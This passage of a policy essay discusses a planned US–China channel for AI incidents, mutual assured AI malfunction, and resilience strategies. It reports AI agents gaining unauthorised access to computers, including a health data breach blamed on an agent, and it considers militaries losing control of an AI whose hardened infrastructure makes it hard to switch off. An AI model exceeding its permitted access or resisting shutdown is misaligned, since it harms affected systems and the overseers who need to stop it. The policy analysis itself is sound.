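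Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) quotes Trump as saying before the summit that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. Xi said the two countries should ensure that AI always stays under human control. Neither leader was proposing to slow AI development.

InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) points out that the announcement included no start date for the channel, no definition of an incident, and no description of the information each side would share. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the governments were still establishing the channel, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state outlet. He also expected them to exchange advice on testing advanced models before release. The next round of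 talks was due in November, but no result appears to be public as of early December.

Experts interviewed in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* suggested different thresholds for a warning. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought one likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. The attack on Hugging Face involved such access, as did a breach of an Australian government health data portal that Australia blamed on an OpenAI agent. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital.

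Triolo's threshold would give the other country more time to protect itself but produce more warnings, including some about incidents that turned out to be minor. Chan's would reserve the channel for emergencies, but an agent might already have spread by the time anyone used it. Under either threshold, a government can warn the other only about incidents it knows of. Triolo said that both countries would first have to make their large AI companies report serious incidents at home.

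A military would find it harder to report its own failures. If the Pentagon told Beijing that it had lost control of an AI and switched off part of its cyber defences, it would reveal a weakness to the adversary most able to exploit it. RAND participants were already worried that other states would take advantage of the crisis, and wanted ways to deter them. But if the Pentagon said nothing and the AI broke into a Chinese network, Beijing might mistake the intrusion for a deliberate attack. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, said that if an incident affected systems that control nuclear weapons, communication should quickly reach the leaders of both countries.

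The channel would be most useful if each side could back up its warnings with evidence. Technical details about an agent would help the other country find and block it, but might also reveal how a secret system works or how the sender detected the problem. Triolo thought the channel's survival would depend on how the governments protect sensitive information. The two governments could agree now on a short list of details to share, which would be much easier than deciding during an attack.

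### Deterrence by sabotage

Under another proposal, "mutual assured AI malfunction", a country that saw a rival close to gaining dominance through AI would threaten to sabotage the rival's project with cyberattacks or, in the extreme case, strikes on data centres. This would give each country a reason not to race ahead recklessly. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the idea that neither side will start a nuclear war if the other can always destroy it in return. But in nuclear deterrence a country threatens to retaliate after an attack, whereas here it would threaten to attack before its rival had used its AI. A country that misjudged its rival's progress could therefore start the conflict it hoped to prevent.

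The threat of sabotage might discourage a government from building an AI that it could not control. It would be much harder to use against an AI already spread across many countries, because bombing one project's data centres would leave the other copies running. The threat could also make a military's own systems harder to stop, because a government that expects sabotage has good reason to hide its data centres, protect their power supplies and keep spare copies of its models elsewhere. If one of those models later went wrong, its operators would have to get past the same protections to stop it.

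Sabotage would also make failures harder to interpret. If a military's AI suddenly started giving bad orders, officials would have to consider whether a rival had caused it, and they might retaliate for a software fault. They could ask the rival through the incident channel, but a rival that had sabotaged the system would probably deny it.

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue for resilience instead. They want the United States to make its AI systems and infrastructure harder to disrupt and to prepare for rapid changes in what adversaries' AI can do, without trying to limit the pace of progress. This avoids the danger of a mistaken first strike. But resilience can mean either keeping a particular AI running through an attack or being able to operate without it. If a military funds only the first, that AI will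 be harder to switch off.
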